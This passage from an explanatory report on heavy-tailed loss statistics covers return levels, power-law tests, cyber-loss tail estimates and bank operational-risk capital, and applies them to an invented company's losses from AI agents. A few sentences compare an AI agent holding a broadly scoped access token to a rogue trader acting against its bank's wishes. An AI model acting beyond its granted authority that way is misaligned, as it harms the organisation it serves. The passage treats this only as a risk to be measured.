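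If ξ is 1 or more, the true average excess is infinite at every threshold, but the sample average is still finite, so software can still draw the plot. Ghosh and Resnick proved that in this case the plot approaches a random curve, rather than a fixed line, as data accumulate. When ξ is above 1, a few enormous losses make up most of the total excess at every threshold. Raising the threshold leaves that total almost unchanged but divides it among fewer losses, so the plot climbs, much as it would for a heavy tail with a finite mean. How high it climbs depends on the size of the largest losses, so two records from the same distribution can produce quite different plots.

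Another flaw in the slope formula is that it implies a finite mean however heavy the tail is, because b/(1 + b) is less than 1 for any positive slope b.

In *A Pareto tail plot without moment restrictions*, Klar (2023) proposes a replacement. For every pair of losses above a threshold, it divides their difference by their sum, then averages these ratios. Each ratio lies between 0 and 1, so the average always exists. For a Pareto distribution, the average is the same at every threshold: about 0.57 when α is 0.5, 0.39 when α is 1 and 0.23 when α is 2.

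Klar tried the plot on 40 wind-catastrophe losses of $2 million or more. Earlier estimates put α between 0.605 and 0.791, implying an infinite mean, and formal tests had found no evidence against a Pareto distribution. On Klar's plot, the average falls from 0.45 for all the losses to 0.16 for the ten largest, equivalent to α rising from 0.79 to 2.89. This fits a Pareto tail poorly, though ten losses is a very small sample. Chen and Wang list wind losses, with α around 0.7, as an infinite-mean example, but this now looks doubtful because they cite one of the analyses that Klar revisits.

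### Return levels

The fitted curve and the yearly number of exceedances together give the return level, the loss size that the company should expect to exceed once in T years. Let λ be the average number of losses above u per year. Losses above some larger amount x then occur at a rate of λ(1 + ξ(x − u)/σ)^(−1/ξ) per year. Setting this rate equal to 1/T and solving for x gives

x_T = u + (σ/ξ)((λT)^ξ − 1).

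The invented company has λ = 8, so (λT)^ξ for a 100-year loss is 800^0.8, or about 210. The 100-year loss is then about $315 million ($1 million + $1.5 million × 209), and the 10-year loss is about $50 million.

Despite its name, a 100-year loss could happen next week. It has a 1% chance of being exceeded in any one year and about a 63% chance over a century. Estimates of the return period can also be badly wrong. In December 1999, about 911 millimetres of rain fell over three days in the Venezuelan state of Vargas, and the landslides killed an estimated 30,000 people. A standard fit to the yearly maxima up to 1998 gave such a storm a return period of about 18 million years, while more sophisticated models gave far more reasonable figures (Belzile and Davison, 2020).

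### How wide the uncertainty is

In large samples the standard error of ξ is about (1 + ξ)/√n. For the invented company it is 1.8/√40, or 0.28, so a 95% interval for ξ runs from about 0.24 to 1.36. The table shows what those values imply if σ stays at $1.2 million.

| ξ | Tail index α | Average excess over $1 million | 100-year loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.24 | 4.2 | $1.6 million | $21 million |
| 0.80 | 1.25 | $6 million | $315 million |
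| 1.36 | 0.74 | Infinite | $7.8 billion |

Five years of data and 40 large losses would be a better record than any company is likely to have for its agents today. It still can't tell the company whether its 100-year loss is a bad quarter or something bigger than the Binance theft. (Holding σ fixed exaggerates the range a little. When two curves fit the same data about equally well, the one with the higher ξ usually has the lower σ.)

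The table's interval at least extends further above the estimate than below it, as it should. A common shortcut, the delta method, computes a standard error for the return level itself and extends the interval equally on both sides of the estimate. With σ again held fixed, this method would put the company's 100-year loss between minus $640 million and $1.3 billion. The lower end is impossible, and the upper end is far too low. Such intervals can also contradict one another. *Inference for extreme values under threshold-based stopping rules* (2019) gives an example in which the lower bound falls as the return period gets longer, even though a 200-year loss can't be smaller than a 100-year loss.

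Profile likelihood avoids this. The analyst takes a candidate value for the 100-year loss, say $1 billion, and finds the best-fitting curve among all those whose 100-year loss is exactly $1 billion. If that curve's log-likelihood is within 1.92 of the maximum, $1 billion is in the 95% interval. Repeating this for other candidates, with σ refitted each time, gives the whole interval, which need not be symmetric. The same procedure works for the tail index, again with σ refitted for each candidate, as *Pareto models for risk management* (2019) describes.

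In a second calculation for Venezuela, Belzile and Davison fitted 142 daily rainfall totals above 27 millimetres. They estimated that the median of the largest daily total in 50 years was 148 millimetres, with a profile interval from 109 to 247. The interval extends about two and a half times as far above the estimate as below it, even though rainfall has a much thinner tail than the company's losses.

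*Extreme Conformal Prediction* (2025) also favours profile likelihood for extreme quantiles, because it usually gives the most cautious upper limit, while bootstrap intervals (from refitting the curve to resampled data) may not reach high enough. In small samples, though, the upper limit can be hard to compute because the likelihood barely falls as the candidate loss grows. Analysts should treat this difficulty as evidence that the data hardly limit how large the loss could be.

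If the estimate of ξ stayed at 0.8, the company would need about 310 exceedances to conclude that its mean loss is finite. At that point 1.96 × 1.8/√n equals 0.2, so the top of the 95% interval drops to 1. At eight exceedances a year, this would take 39 years. Because the estimate varies from sample to sample, even that much data would give only about a 50% chance of excluding 1. An 80% chance would take roughly 640 exceedances. Lowering the threshold would supply them sooner but add bias.

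### Testing a power law against its rivals

The methods above assume a generalized Pareto distribution. Other researchers have studied how to test whether data support a power law at all. Clauset, Shalizi and Newman (2007), in *Power-law distributions in empirical data*, criticise the habit of plotting a distribution on logarithmic axes and declaring a power law if the result looks straight. They propose a three-step test.

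The analyst first fits a pure power law above every possible starting point, using the Hill estimator. They then choose the starting point that minimises the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, which is the largest gap between the cumulative distributions of the data and the fitted curve.

The analyst then checks whether that gap is larger than chance would explain. To do this, the analyst generates about 2,500 artificial data sets, drawing the large values from the fitted power law and the small ones from the real data, then fits a new power law to each set and measures the gap between them. The analyst rejects the power law if 10% or fewer of the artificial sets have a larger gap than the real data.

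Passing that check shows only that a power law is plausible. The last step compares it with other distributions, such as a lognormal or a power law with a cutoff. The cutoff multiplies the power-law density by e^(−cx), for some positive c, so that it eventually falls exponentially. The comparison takes the ratio of the likelihoods of the data under the two models and estimates how much that ratio would vary by chance, so it may show that neither model fits significantly better.

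Clauset and colleagues tested 24 data sets that other researchers had described as power laws, and 17 passed the goodness-of-fit check. When they compared the power law with a lognormal, they could rule out the lognormal for only one of the 24, the sizes of files sent over the web, and the power law had failed the goodness-of-fit check there too. Adding a cutoff to the power law clearly improved the fit for almost a dozen of the data sets, including earthquakes and solar flares.

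Four of the data sets (wars, electrical blackouts, religious denominations and bird sightings) had fewer than 100 observations in the tail. For all four, both a power law and a lognormal were plausible. The power law fitted to the wars had a tail index of 0.7 and therefore an infinite mean, but a lognormal would have a finite mean.

Small samples seldom distinguish a power law from a lognormal because the two look similar on logarithmic axes. The power law is a straight line and the lognormal is part of a parabola, which looks straight over a short enough range. In simulations by Clauset and colleagues, samples of up to 100 observations drawn from a lognormal, or even from an exponential, typically passed the power-law check.

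The invented company faces the same difficulty. If its losses came from the lognormal in the first section's table, still with eight a year above $1 million, five years of data would contain about one loss above $10 million on average, compared with three or four under the fitted generalized Pareto. The data could easily fail to show that difference by chance, and a lognormal with a slightly wider spread would make it smaller still. But the lognormal's 100-year loss is about $45 million, a seventh of the generalized Pareto's $315 million.

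Belzile and Davison cite work showing that the test's rule for choosing the starting point tends to set it too high and gives less accurate estimates of the tail than a well-chosen threshold would. The test also checks for an exact power law, so it can reject a generalized Pareto whose tail becomes a power law only further out. In a large sample, it may reject a model that would estimate a return level well.

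When statistical tests are inconclusive, Clauset and colleagues recommend considering what mechanism produced the data. A company can do some of this for its own agents. If an agent can spend no more than $50,000 a day and someone reviews its account every evening, the company has good reason to expect a cutoff, provided the limit holds. An agent with credentials for many customers' databases has no comparable limit near the losses recorded so far. For that agent, it would be risky to estimate a 100-year loss from a lognormal chosen because it fits slightly better.

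## What cyber losses show about tails

Researchers have been estimating the tails of cyber losses since at least 2010. Their estimates of the tail index α fall on both sides of 1, so some imply a finite average loss and others an infinite one. Much of the variation arises because the studies counted different things as losses.

| What the researchers measured | Estimated α |
|---|---|
| Records stolen in hacks of US organisations after 2015 | 0.3 to 0.4 |
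| Publicly reported dollar losses, mostly of US companies | Mostly below 0.5 |
| Number of insured organisations hit by one event | 0.74 |
| Losses that victims reported to French police | 1.24 |

### Stolen records

US states require organisations to report data breaches, which gave researchers an early public record. They usually measure a breach by the number of personal records taken, such as card numbers or email accounts. Maillart and Sornette, in *Heavy-tailed distribution of cyber-risks* (2010), found that breach sizes were extremely heavy-tailed. Wheatley, Maillart and Sornette concluded in 2016 that the tail was getting heavier, but Edwards, Hofmeyr and Forrest argued in *Hype and heavy tails* (2016) that it was not.

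*Data breaches in the catastrophe framework & beyond* (Wheatley, Hofmann and Sornette, 2019) analyzes 1,713 US breaches of more than 10,000 records each, from January 2005 to September 2017. One in ten exceeded a million records. If sizes follow a power law, breaches above a given size become ten times rarer when that size increases a hundredfold, which corresponds to an α of 0.5.

The trend depends on the cause of the breach. The yearly number of breaches above 50,000 records stayed roughly constant for all causes combined. But hacks by outsiders became more common, by about 8% a year for those above 10,000 records and 19% a year for those above a million. Lost devices, accidental disclosures and insider thefts showed no such growth. Pooling all causes could easily hide a trend confined to hacks, which may partly explain the disagreement in 2016.

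Wheatley and colleagues also fitted a Pareto distribution to successive groups of 50 hacks. The estimated α fell from 0.6–0.7 before 2007 to 0.3–0.4 after 2015. The standard error of each estimate is about 0.05 to 0.09, so chance probably doesn't explain the whole drop. A change in the victims might explain some of it. The median breach at a large web company involved 6 million records, compared with 60,000 at other businesses, and large web companies accounted for 5.7 billion of the 7.9 billion hacked records. If those companies came to hold more data, the tail would get heavier even without more skilful hackers.

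The very largest breaches are smaller than a Pareto distribution would predict. For hacks since 2014, a pure Pareto fitted significantly worse than one cut off at 3 billion records, the size of the largest hack. A lognormal fitted about as well as the truncated Pareto. Breach sizes must have some ceiling, because a thief can't take more records than a company holds.

Setting a maximum loss makes the mean finite, but the mean then depends heavily on the maximum chosen. To forecast future hacks, Wheatley and colleagues used an α of 0.35, a minimum of 10,000 records and a maximum of 10 billion, which give a mean of about 43 million records per hack. Raising the maximum to 100 billion would multiply the mean by about 4.5, with no change in the past data.

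Their forecast for the second half of 2018 had a median of 0.5 billion hacked records and about a 5% chance of more than 7 billion. They later gave the actual total as about 4.5 billion and called it close to the median. But 4.5 billion is nine times the median and not far below their 90th percentile of 5.4 billion, so either the count or the comparison must be wrong.

### From records to dollars

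Large breaches cost less per record than small ones. Wheatley and colleagues cite surveys by the Ponemon Institute that put the average cost in 2018 at $148 a record for breaches of up to 100,000 records, but about $7 a record for breaches of around 50 million. Press reports on even larger breaches suggest $1 to $5 a record.

They also cite two estimates of how the total cost of a breach grows with its size. Jacobs studied breaches of moderate size and found that cost grows as the number of records raised to the power 0.76. Romanosky included larger breaches and found a power of 0.3.

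The difference between those two powers determines whether the mean cost is finite. If cost is proportional to N^b, where N is the number of records, then the cost exceeds x when N exceeds a multiple of x^(1/b), so the tail index of the cost is α/b. With α at 0.35, a power of 0.76 gives a tail index of 0.46 and an infinite mean, while a power of 0.3 gives a tail index of 1.17 and a finite mean.

Neither power can safely be extended to the largest breaches. If the cost per record stops falling at about a dollar, total cost then grows in proportion to the number of records, and its tail index returns to 0.35. Counts of stolen records therefore aren't enough to tell whether the mean cost of a breach is finite.

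### Losses in dollars

Eling and Wirfs, in *What are the actual costs of cyber risk events?* (2019), avoided the conversion by taking 1,579 cyber incidents from a database of operational losses. Wheatley and colleagues report that these losses all exceeded $100,000, with a median of $1.5 million and a mean of $43 million. Eling and Wirfs inferred that costs were not getting worse, and Wheatley and colleagues suggest that companies had become better at limiting the damage.

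Malavasi, Peters and colleagues (2021), in *Cyber Risk Frequency, Severity and Insurance Viability*, used a much larger database from the company Advisen, which collects cyber events from news reports, regulators and breach notices. It held 132,126 events from 2008 to 2020, but only 3,792, under 3%, included both a dollar loss and the company details the analysis needed. Hill estimates of α were mostly below 0.5 across event types and business sectors. Malavasi and colleagues conclude that cyber losses generally have an infinite mean.

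The estimates are probably too low, for at least two reasons. First, a loss amount seems more likely to become public when it is large or ends in a lawsuit, which makes the tail look heavier. Second, when Malavasi and colleagues fitted generalized Pareto distributions, they chose the lowest threshold that passed a goodness-of-fit test. For network and website disruptions they kept all 159 losses, starting at $600, so the fit mostly describes ordinary losses.

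*Cyber Loss Model Risk Translates to Premium Mispricing and Risk Sensitivity* (Peters, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2023) includes a more extreme case from the same database. Some of its fits start at the smallest loss in each sector. In the information sector that loss is $1, and maximum likelihood gives an α of 0.09. If losses followed that Pareto distribution, the largest of the sector's 668 losses would typically exceed 10^31 dollars, but the largest on record is $5 billion. When a paper on cyber risk gives a tail index this low, it is worth checking where the fit starts.

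The largest entries may also be inaccurate. Peters and colleagues explain that each total combines items such as lost income, fines, legal fees and damages, that totals above $1 billion are often rounded guesses, and that defendants may never pay large awards in full. The largest losses listed for five sectors are $1 billion, $2 billion (in two sectors), $4 billion and $5 billion, which look like rounded figures.

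Peters and colleagues therefore re-estimated the tail without the largest losses, using a version of the Hill estimator that corrects for the omission. If the losses followed an exact Pareto distribution, leaving out the top few would not change the estimate on average. But in two of the five sectors with the most losses (finance and insurance, and administrative services), α rose above 1 as soon as they removed any. In the other three, the tail stayed very heavy, though the estimates varied with the number removed. Removing losses also lowered the calculated premiums, by up to 86% in finance and 93% in administrative services.

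So in two sectors, whether the mean is estimated to be infinite depends on a handful of doubtful entries. Trimming them is right if they are mistakes, but if they are real, it removes the events that matter most. The only way to find out is to check the individual cases.

The dollar data also give little support for a worsening tail. In one set of models, Malavasi and colleagues found that the tail index rose over time for some types of event and fell for others. When they allowed more flexible trends, the best model by their comparison criterion had a constant tail.

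### Lognormal or power law

Malavasi and colleagues compared several distributions on all 3,792 losses. The lognormal did best, with a log-likelihood of −7,826 compared with −8,091 for the generalized Pareto, but a goodness-of-fit test rejected both. Results varied by type of event. The lognormal fitted malicious data breaches well (p = 0.92), while the test rejected the generalized Pareto. For IT configuration errors, the test rejected the lognormal but not the generalized Pareto. It rejected neither for network and website disruptions.

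These comparisons provide less evidence about the tail than they seem to, because most of the 3,792 losses are small. A curve that fits the small losses closely will fit best overall even if it is wrong about the largest ones. Edwards and colleagues and several later studies have also treated the lognormal and the generalized Pareto as workable alternatives for cyber losses. An analyst can't rely on either choice to determine whether the mean is finite, because every lognormal has a finite mean, however poorly the data constrain its tail.

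### A finite mean from police complaints

*Building up Cyber Resilience by Better Grasping Cyber Risk* (Dacorogna, Debbabi and Kratz, 2022) gives the clearest estimate above 1. It analyses 208,037 complaints made to the Gendarmerie, the police force for rural and suburban France, from July 2015 to April 2019. Of these, 60,985 included a loss amount. The median loss was €522, the mean €3,477 and the largest about €8.1 million.

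The researchers read the 1,100 complaints with the largest losses, which few people can do with a commercial database. They found few errors, and most were missing decimal points that turned, for example, €500.00 into €50,000. Such an error can make a petty fraud count as an extreme loss when the tail is fitted.

Dacorogna and colleagues then fitted a single model to all the losses, using a lognormal for ordinary losses and a generalized Pareto above a threshold that their algorithm set at about €10,000. They estimated α at 1.24, with an interval from 1.21 to 1.26, and concluded that the mean loss is finite.

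That interval understates the uncertainty because it leaves out the choice of method. Other methods on the same data gave values of 1/ξ from about 1.02 to 1.61. The lowest came from maximum likelihood, which gave a ξ of 0.98 with an interval from 0.93 to 1.04, so it does not rule out an infinite mean. The Hill estimate of ξ was similar, at 0.96. Its published interval is 0.55 to 1.37, although the usual formula gives about 0.93 to 1.00 for the 2,994 losses above the threshold.

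Even if the estimate of 1.24 is right, it applies only to a particular kind of loss. Fraud accounts for 87% of the complaints above €500, and the great majority of complainants are individuals, who can't lose much more than they own. Victims in the big cities go to a different police force. These losses could have a finite mean even if an infinite-mean model is right for companies' losses.

### Catastrophes and "cyber kittens"

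An insurer also has to worry about accumulation events, which are easy to miss in a database that lists each victim's loss separately.

The historical record of cyber catastrophes is short. *Rewriting History* (Johansmeyer, 2026) lists 24 over about 30 years, each with an economic loss of at least $800 million. Only six of them occurred in the last decade, and 82% of the total loss dates from 1998 to 2004. The count depends on how a catastrophe is defined. Two organisations that track catastrophes for insurers use insured losses instead, with thresholds of $250 million worldwide for one and $500 million in the United States for the other.

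In *Simplifying Cyber Cat(astrophe)s with Cyber Kittens*, Henderson, Solomko and colleagues (2026) tried to make up for the shortage of catastrophes by adding smaller events. A "cyber kitten" is an event with at least two victims and a total loss below $1 billion. They assume that kittens and catastrophes come from the same distribution, so they can use the many small events to estimate the slope of the tail.

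Google's Gemini model used the descriptions of cyber insurance claims from 2020 to 2024 to classify each claim as a one-off or as part of a wider event. Merging duplicate labels and dropping events with a single victim left more than 150 events linked to over 5,000 claims. A manual check found 4 errors among 300 claims assigned to events and none among 300 labelled as one-offs.

Henderson and colleagues measured each event by its number of victims instead of its cost, because deductibles and policy limits distort insurance payments and some claims were still open. They gave more weight to claims from years with fewer claims. All four catastrophes on Johansmeyer's list for those years ranked among the ten largest events. The top three were the breach of the file-transfer software MOVEit, the attack on the health payments company Change Healthcare and the faulty update from the security company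 CrowdStrike. An attack on CDK Global, which supplies software to car dealers, ranked seventh.

The best-fitting power law had a density exponent of 1.74, and therefore a tail index α of 0.74. As in the first section's table, which uses the same α for the Pareto distribution, a tenfold larger event is about 5.5 times rarer. (The exponent in this calculation is misprinted in the paper as −1.74, which would make the event 55 times rarer, but the stated answer matches the correct exponent, −0.74.) If the fit used 150 events, the 95% interval for α would run from about 0.62 to 0.86. With only 50, its upper end would still be just below 1, so if the power law is right, the mean is infinite.

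The data are consistent with a power law but don't establish that it is right. The power law comfortably passed Clauset and colleagues' goodness-of-fit test, with a p-value of 0.52. But a lognormal and a power law with a cutoff both fitted slightly better on average, and none of the differences was close to statistically significant. Henderson and colleagues kept the pure power law because they wanted a worst case.

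### How reassuring is one event in 206 years?

To estimate return periods, they resampled their events 10,000 times, fitted a power law to each sample and averaged the results. The last column below shows the return periods if α is fixed at 0.74 and an event the size of MOVEit happens every 4.2 years.

| Size relative to MOVEit | Average return period (years) | Standard deviation (years) | With α fixed at 0.74 (years) |
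|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.2 | 2.9 | 4.2 |
| 10 | 28 | 40 | 23 |
| 100 | 206 | 621 | 127 |
| 250 | 474 | 1,904 | 250 |
| 1,000 | 906 | 4,486 | 697 |

Henderson and colleagues assume a loss of $2 billion for MOVEit, so an event 100 times as large would cost $200 billion. They point out that five natural disasters in the past 20 years cost more than $100 billion, and two of those cost more than $200 billion. They conclude that a cyber loss of this size would be massive but manageable for the global insurance market.

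The figure of 206 years is a weak basis for that conclusion. Its standard deviation is three times the estimate. It is also an average across resamples, and a few with thin tails raise it by giving return periods of thousands of years. An insurer needs the average yearly chance of the event, and averaging the chances instead of the return periods would give a shorter period. The figure for the largest event is inconsistent with the others. If every resample follows a power law, the increase in return period between events 100 and 250 times MOVEit's size implies an average of at least 1,670 years at 1,000 times, but the reported average is 906.

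Johansmeyer's list provides a rough check on the fit. If MOVEit's loss is taken as $1 billion, the list contains nine events from 1998 to 2026 that cost at least ten times as much. The fit predicts about one, and if it were correct, the chance of seeing nine or more would be around one in a million. Henderson and colleagues reply that most of the losses came before 2005, and that only one event since then cost ten times as much as CrowdStrike's $1.7 billion. That's a reasonable defence if the conditions of those early years won't return. But their claims data cover only five years, in which no event cost more than $1.7 billion, and an insurer can't use them to judge whether a period like 1998 to 2004 could happen again.

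Converting victims to dollars adds more uncertainty. MOVEit had the most victims but cost less than CrowdStrike, which had the third most. If cost grows more slowly than the number of victims, the dollar tail is thinner than 0.74 suggests, and if cost grows as the number of victims raised to a power below 0.74, the mean is finite. If the cost per victim is fat-tailed with an index below 0.74, the dollar tail is heavier. Malavasi and colleagues' estimates for single companies point towards the heavier tail, though they are probably too low.

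The comparison with natural disasters also stops at $200 billion, but with a tail index (α) of 0.74, most of the expected cost comes from larger losses. If α is fixed at that value, events between $2 billion and $20 billion would cost an average of $1.1 billion a year. Events between $20 billion and $200 billion would add $2 billion a year, and those between $200 billion and $2 trillion another $3.7 billion. The $200 billion figure is a return level, so larger losses are possible, although Henderson and colleagues describe it as an upper bound.

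Cyber losses may have a ceiling because companies can react as an attack spreads. During the 2017 NotPetya attack, companies that had not yet caught the malware shut down their computers as they heard the news, which limited the damage. A similar reaction could stop a future attack long before losses reached trillions of dollars. Shutting down computers would help less against a faulty update that reaches every customer within minutes.

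The claims include no event larger than MOVEit, so they can't show how large a loss could get. The fitted curve implies that events above $2 billion cost an average of about $3 billion a year if no event can exceed $200 billion, and more than $13 billion a year if the limit is $20 trillion.

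## What bank operational losses show about tails

Regulators have collected data on banks' operational losses since the early 2000s, so the record depends less on press coverage than most cyber data do. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which sets international standards for bank capital, defines operational risk as the risk of loss from "inadequate or failed internal processes, people and systems or from external events". The definition includes legal costs but excludes damage to a bank's reputation (Ames, Schuermann and Scott, *Bank Capital for Operational Risk*, 2015).

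Hofert (2014) lists fraud, computer faults and "fat finger" trades, in which someone types the wrong figure, as examples of operational losses. At the American bank Allfirst, rogue trading cost $691 million. In cases like these, a person or program with authority over the bank's money does something the bank did not want. An AI agent with a broadly scoped access token can do the same. Ames and colleagues add that a bank can end its exposure to a falling share price by selling the shares, but it can't end its exposure to its own staff in a similar way, and nobody knows in advance how much a rogue trader could lose.

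### How a bank's model turns losses into capital

Capital is a bank's own money, which absorbs losses before depositors do. Basel II, the Committee's 2004 accord, offered three ways to calculate how much capital a bank needed for operational risk. The simplest took 15% of the bank's average annual gross income. The second took 12%, 15% or 18% of the income from each of eight business lines. The third, the advanced measurement approach, let a bank use its own statistical model. Degen, Embrechts and Lambrigger (2007), in *The Quantitative Modeling of Operational Risk*, explain that regulators left the choice of model open because they hoped for healthy competition between banks' modelling teams. American regulators required their large banks to use models.

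Many banks chose the loss distribution approach, which *Implementing Loss Distribution Approach for Operational Risk* (2009) describes. The bank sorts its losses by business line and by type of event, such as internal fraud. For each category it fits one distribution to the yearly frequency, N, and another to the severity, X. The year's total is

S = X₁ + X₂ + … + X_N.

Dutta and Perry (2006), in *A Tale of Tails*, simulated the distribution of S. For each simulated year, they drew N from a Poisson distribution, the standard model for counts of independent events, then drew N loss sizes and added them up to get S. After a million simulated years, they took the 99.9% quantile of S, the total that one year in 1,000 exceeds. Basel II required banks using their own models to hold capital at that level.

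When severities are heavy-tailed, a shortcut replaces the simulation. *Robust Estimation of Operational Risk* (2010) describes it as the single-loss approximation. If F is the cumulative distribution of loss sizes and λ is the average number of losses a year, then

capital ≈ F⁻¹(1 − 0.001/λ).

This is the 1,000-year return level for a single loss. In the worst year out of 1,000, one enormous loss typically makes up most of the total, and the bank's other losses that year hardly matter. (If the mean is finite, adding the expected total of those other losses makes the approximation more accurate.)

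For a power-law tail, Dutta and Perry give the capital as τ(1,000N)^ξ, where N is now the yearly number of losses above a threshold τ. The table applies this to a hypothetical bank with 20 losses a year above $1 million.

| Tail index α | Mean loss | Capital at the 99.9% level |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Finite | $141 million |
| 1.2 | Finite | $3.8 billion |
| 1 | Infinite | $20 billion |
| 0.7 | Infinite | $1.4 trillion |

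Such a figure is useful only if the bank knows its tail index quite precisely.

### Moscadelli's estimates

In 2002 the Basel Committee collected more than 47,000 losses from 89 banks. In *The modelling of operational risk*, Moscadelli (2004) pooled them by business line and fitted the tails with the peaks-over-threshold method. This described the largest losses better than conventional actuarial distributions did. Chen and Wang report that his tail indices for the eight business lines ranged from 0.7 to 1.2. Six were below 1, which implies an infinite mean, but only two of these were significantly below 1 at the 95% confidence level. A finite mean therefore remains possible in the other six business lines.

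Using other data, Giacometti, Rachev and colleagues also estimated a tail index below 1 in *Heavy-tailed distributional model for operational losses*. Moscadelli's capital figures were less alarming than the last row of the table might suggest. According to Degen and colleagues, they were reasonable for the pooled business lines and broadly supported Basel II's overall charge of 15% of income, but the riskiness of individual lines varied much more than the official range of 12% to 18% implies.

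Moscadelli had little choice but to pool losses from different banks. In a similar American exercise in 2004, only seven of the 23 institutions submitted at least 1,000 losses. The median among the other 16 was below 200, and most of those losses would have been too small to help much in estimating the tail. Pooling provides enough large losses to fit the tail, but it assumes that losses at different banks follow the same distribution.

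### How finite-mean losses can look infinite

In *Infinite-mean models and the LDA for operational risk*, Nešlehová, Embrechts and Chavez-Demoulin (2006) examined what such estimates would imply for banks, including whether spreading risks still helps when the mean is infinite. One of their main concerns, as Dutta and Perry summarise it, is that the data may be contaminated. If a record mixes losses from several distributions, the estimate of ξ can be wrong.

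A simple mixture shows how this can happen. Suppose that 99% of a bank's recorded losses are frauds, which follow a Pareto distribution starting at $10,000, and 1% are lawsuits, which follow a Pareto starting at $1 million. Both distributions have a tail index of 1.5, so their means are finite. Among losses above $100,000, about three-quarters are frauds and a quarter are lawsuits. Every lawsuit loss is at least ten times that threshold, which makes the tail look heavier than it is. In a large sample, the Hill estimator with that threshold would give a tail index of about 0.82, and an analyst would wrongly conclude that the mean is infinite.

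Raising the threshold to $1 million would solve the problem here, because both kinds of loss follow the same power law above that point. A real pool contains banks of many sizes and dozens of kinds of loss, so there may be no threshold that fully solves the problem and still leaves enough data.

Tail estimates can be misleading even when all the losses come from a single distribution. Degen and colleagues simulated a million losses from a distribution with a true tail index of 5 (ξ = 0.2), which means a finite mean and variance. The Hill plot was flat enough to look reliable, but it settled at a ξ of about 1.2, which implies an infinite mean. The distribution approaches its limiting power law so slowly that even the largest of the million losses are still far from following it.

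That simulation used a more skewed distribution than Dutta and Perry had fitted to real banks. With parameters close to theirs, the estimate of ξ was about 0.7 when the true value was 0.2. This error is still very large, but the estimated mean is finite. So Degen and colleagues showed that a spurious infinite mean can arise without bad data, but not that this happened in Moscadelli's estimates.

Pooling losses from different banks can't be the whole explanation either. Dutta and Perry analysed each of their seven banks separately, using only that bank's internal losses of $10,000 or more. The peaks-over-threshold method estimated an infinite mean for more than half of the banks, whatever the threshold. Each bank's data still mixed several business lines and types of event, so contamination within a bank is still possible.

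### Seven banks, many models

Dutta and Perry examined whether the choice of severity model affects a bank's capital. They fitted a range of distributions to the same losses and checked, among other things, whether each one fitted the data and produced a realistic amount of capital. They counted an amount as realistic if it was below 3% of the bank's total assets, a limit they admitted was arbitrary.

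Thin-tailed models such as the exponential fitted badly. Several heavier-tailed models fitted well enough but gave implausible results. A generalized Pareto distribution fitted to the largest 5% of losses produced a capital requirement larger than total assets at three of the seven banks. Goodness-of-fit tests did not reveal this problem, because they accepted the generalized Pareto at almost every threshold that left 1,000 or fewer losses in the tail.

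Their preferred model was the g-and-h distribution, which transforms a standard normal variable Z:

X = a + b · ((e^(gZ) − 1)/g) · e^(hZ²/2).

The parameter g controls the skew, and h controls the tail. If h is zero, X is a shifted and rescaled lognormal. If h is positive, the tail is eventually a power law with index 1/h. For whole banks, Dutta and Perry's estimates of h ranged from 0.10 to 0.35, so the tail index was between about 3 and 10. The g-and-h therefore implied a finite mean and variance for the same data that implied an infinite mean under peaks over threshold.

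The g-and-h distribution gave a reasonable capital requirement for every bank, with a median of 0.79% of assets. Drawing losses at random from each bank's own record gave a median of 0.27%, but that method assumes that no future loss will exceed the largest past one.

These results make the argument for the g-and-h look stronger than it is. A ceiling on plausible capital favours models with thinner tails, so staying below it is poor evidence about how large losses can get. Dutta and Perry also judged the fit of the g-and-h from quantile plots, without the formal tests they applied to its rivals. They were right to reject results above 100% of assets, because a bank can't lose more than it owns. But a loss above 3% of assets is plausible. The British bank Barings collapsed in 1995 after a single trader's hidden losses.

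De Fontnouvelle, Rosengren and Jordan (2007), in *Implications of Alternative Operational Risk Modeling Techniques*, were more hopeful about internal models because they found similar results across six large banks. Such agreement would help regulators compare banks, but it is weaker evidence that the models are right, because banks that use the same method on similarly short records can all make the same error.

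### Estimating a 1,000-year loss from a few years of data

The 99.9% standard makes each of these problems worse. In five years, the invented bank would record about 100 losses above $1 million, but its capital depends on a loss size that only one in 20,000 such losses exceeds. A loss that large would occur about once every 1,000 years, on average.

Models that give similar estimates for ordinary large losses can give different estimates for rarer ones. Degen and colleagues compared three methods on 2,167 Danish fire insurance claims. At the 99% level, all three estimates were between 26 and 28 million kroner. At 99.9%, the estimates were 132 million from the raw data, 121 million from peaks over threshold and 102 million from the g-and-h distribution. The 99.9% level was still within the range of the recorded claims, whereas the bank needs the 99.995% quantile of its losses above $1 million.

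*On the Selection of Loss Severity Distributions to Model Operational Risk* (2021) explains that capital estimates change mainly when a bank changes its severity model, which describes the sizes of its losses. The number of losses in each category tends to follow a predictable pattern, so it contributes less to the instability.

A single new loss can greatly increase a bank's capital requirement. Suppose the invented bank has recorded 100 losses above $1 million in five years and the Hill estimate of ξ is 0.8. The power-law formula gives a capital requirement of about $2.8 billion. If the record contained one further loss of $1 billion, the estimate of ξ would rise to 0.86 and the requirement to $5.1 billion, an increase of more than twice the loss itself.

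Ames and colleagues complain that this means required capital only goes up. After a large loss, banks usually fix the cause, and other banks often do the same. The models don't account for the fix, but the loss stays in the data and raises the requirement. The complaint has some merit, although a bank that has just lost $1 billion has also learned that losses of that size are possible. Two of the three authors had ties to the consultancy Oliver Wyman, and the third consulted for State Street, a large American bank, so they had a stake in the question.

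The way a bank classifies its losses can also make estimates of required capital unstable. The banks that rigged LIBOR, a benchmark interest rate, could have recorded their penalties as internal fraud or as improper business practice. Ames and colleagues point out that a large loss may have no visible effect on required capital in one category but increase it enormously in another. American regulators fined financial institutions $31.3 billion in 2012, $43.4 billion in 2013 and $61.7 billion in 2014.

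The records had flaws, even though banks kept them for this purpose. In the 2004 American data, Dutta and Perry found a suspicious number of losses dated to the last day of a month, quarter or year, and many amounts rounded to multiples of $10,000. Only ten of the 23 institutions said their data were complete. Several banks changed their reporting so much over time that Dutta and Perry discarded early years with too few losses.

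Banks got more data by sharing their loss records. By 2015 a consortium called the Operational Riskdata eXchange had 65 member firms and records of about 350,000 losses above €20,000. To protect its members, it removed each bank's name and the account of what went wrong. An analyst could see that some bank had suffered a huge loss from a given type of event, but could not tell whether the same thing could happen at their own bank.

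In *Challenges and pitfalls in measuring operational risk from loss data*, Cope, Mignola and colleagues (2009) asked whether any bank could meet the 99.9% standard with the internal and external data then available. They judged many of the problems "insurmountable" and recommended changing the rules.

### Why regulators abandoned internal models

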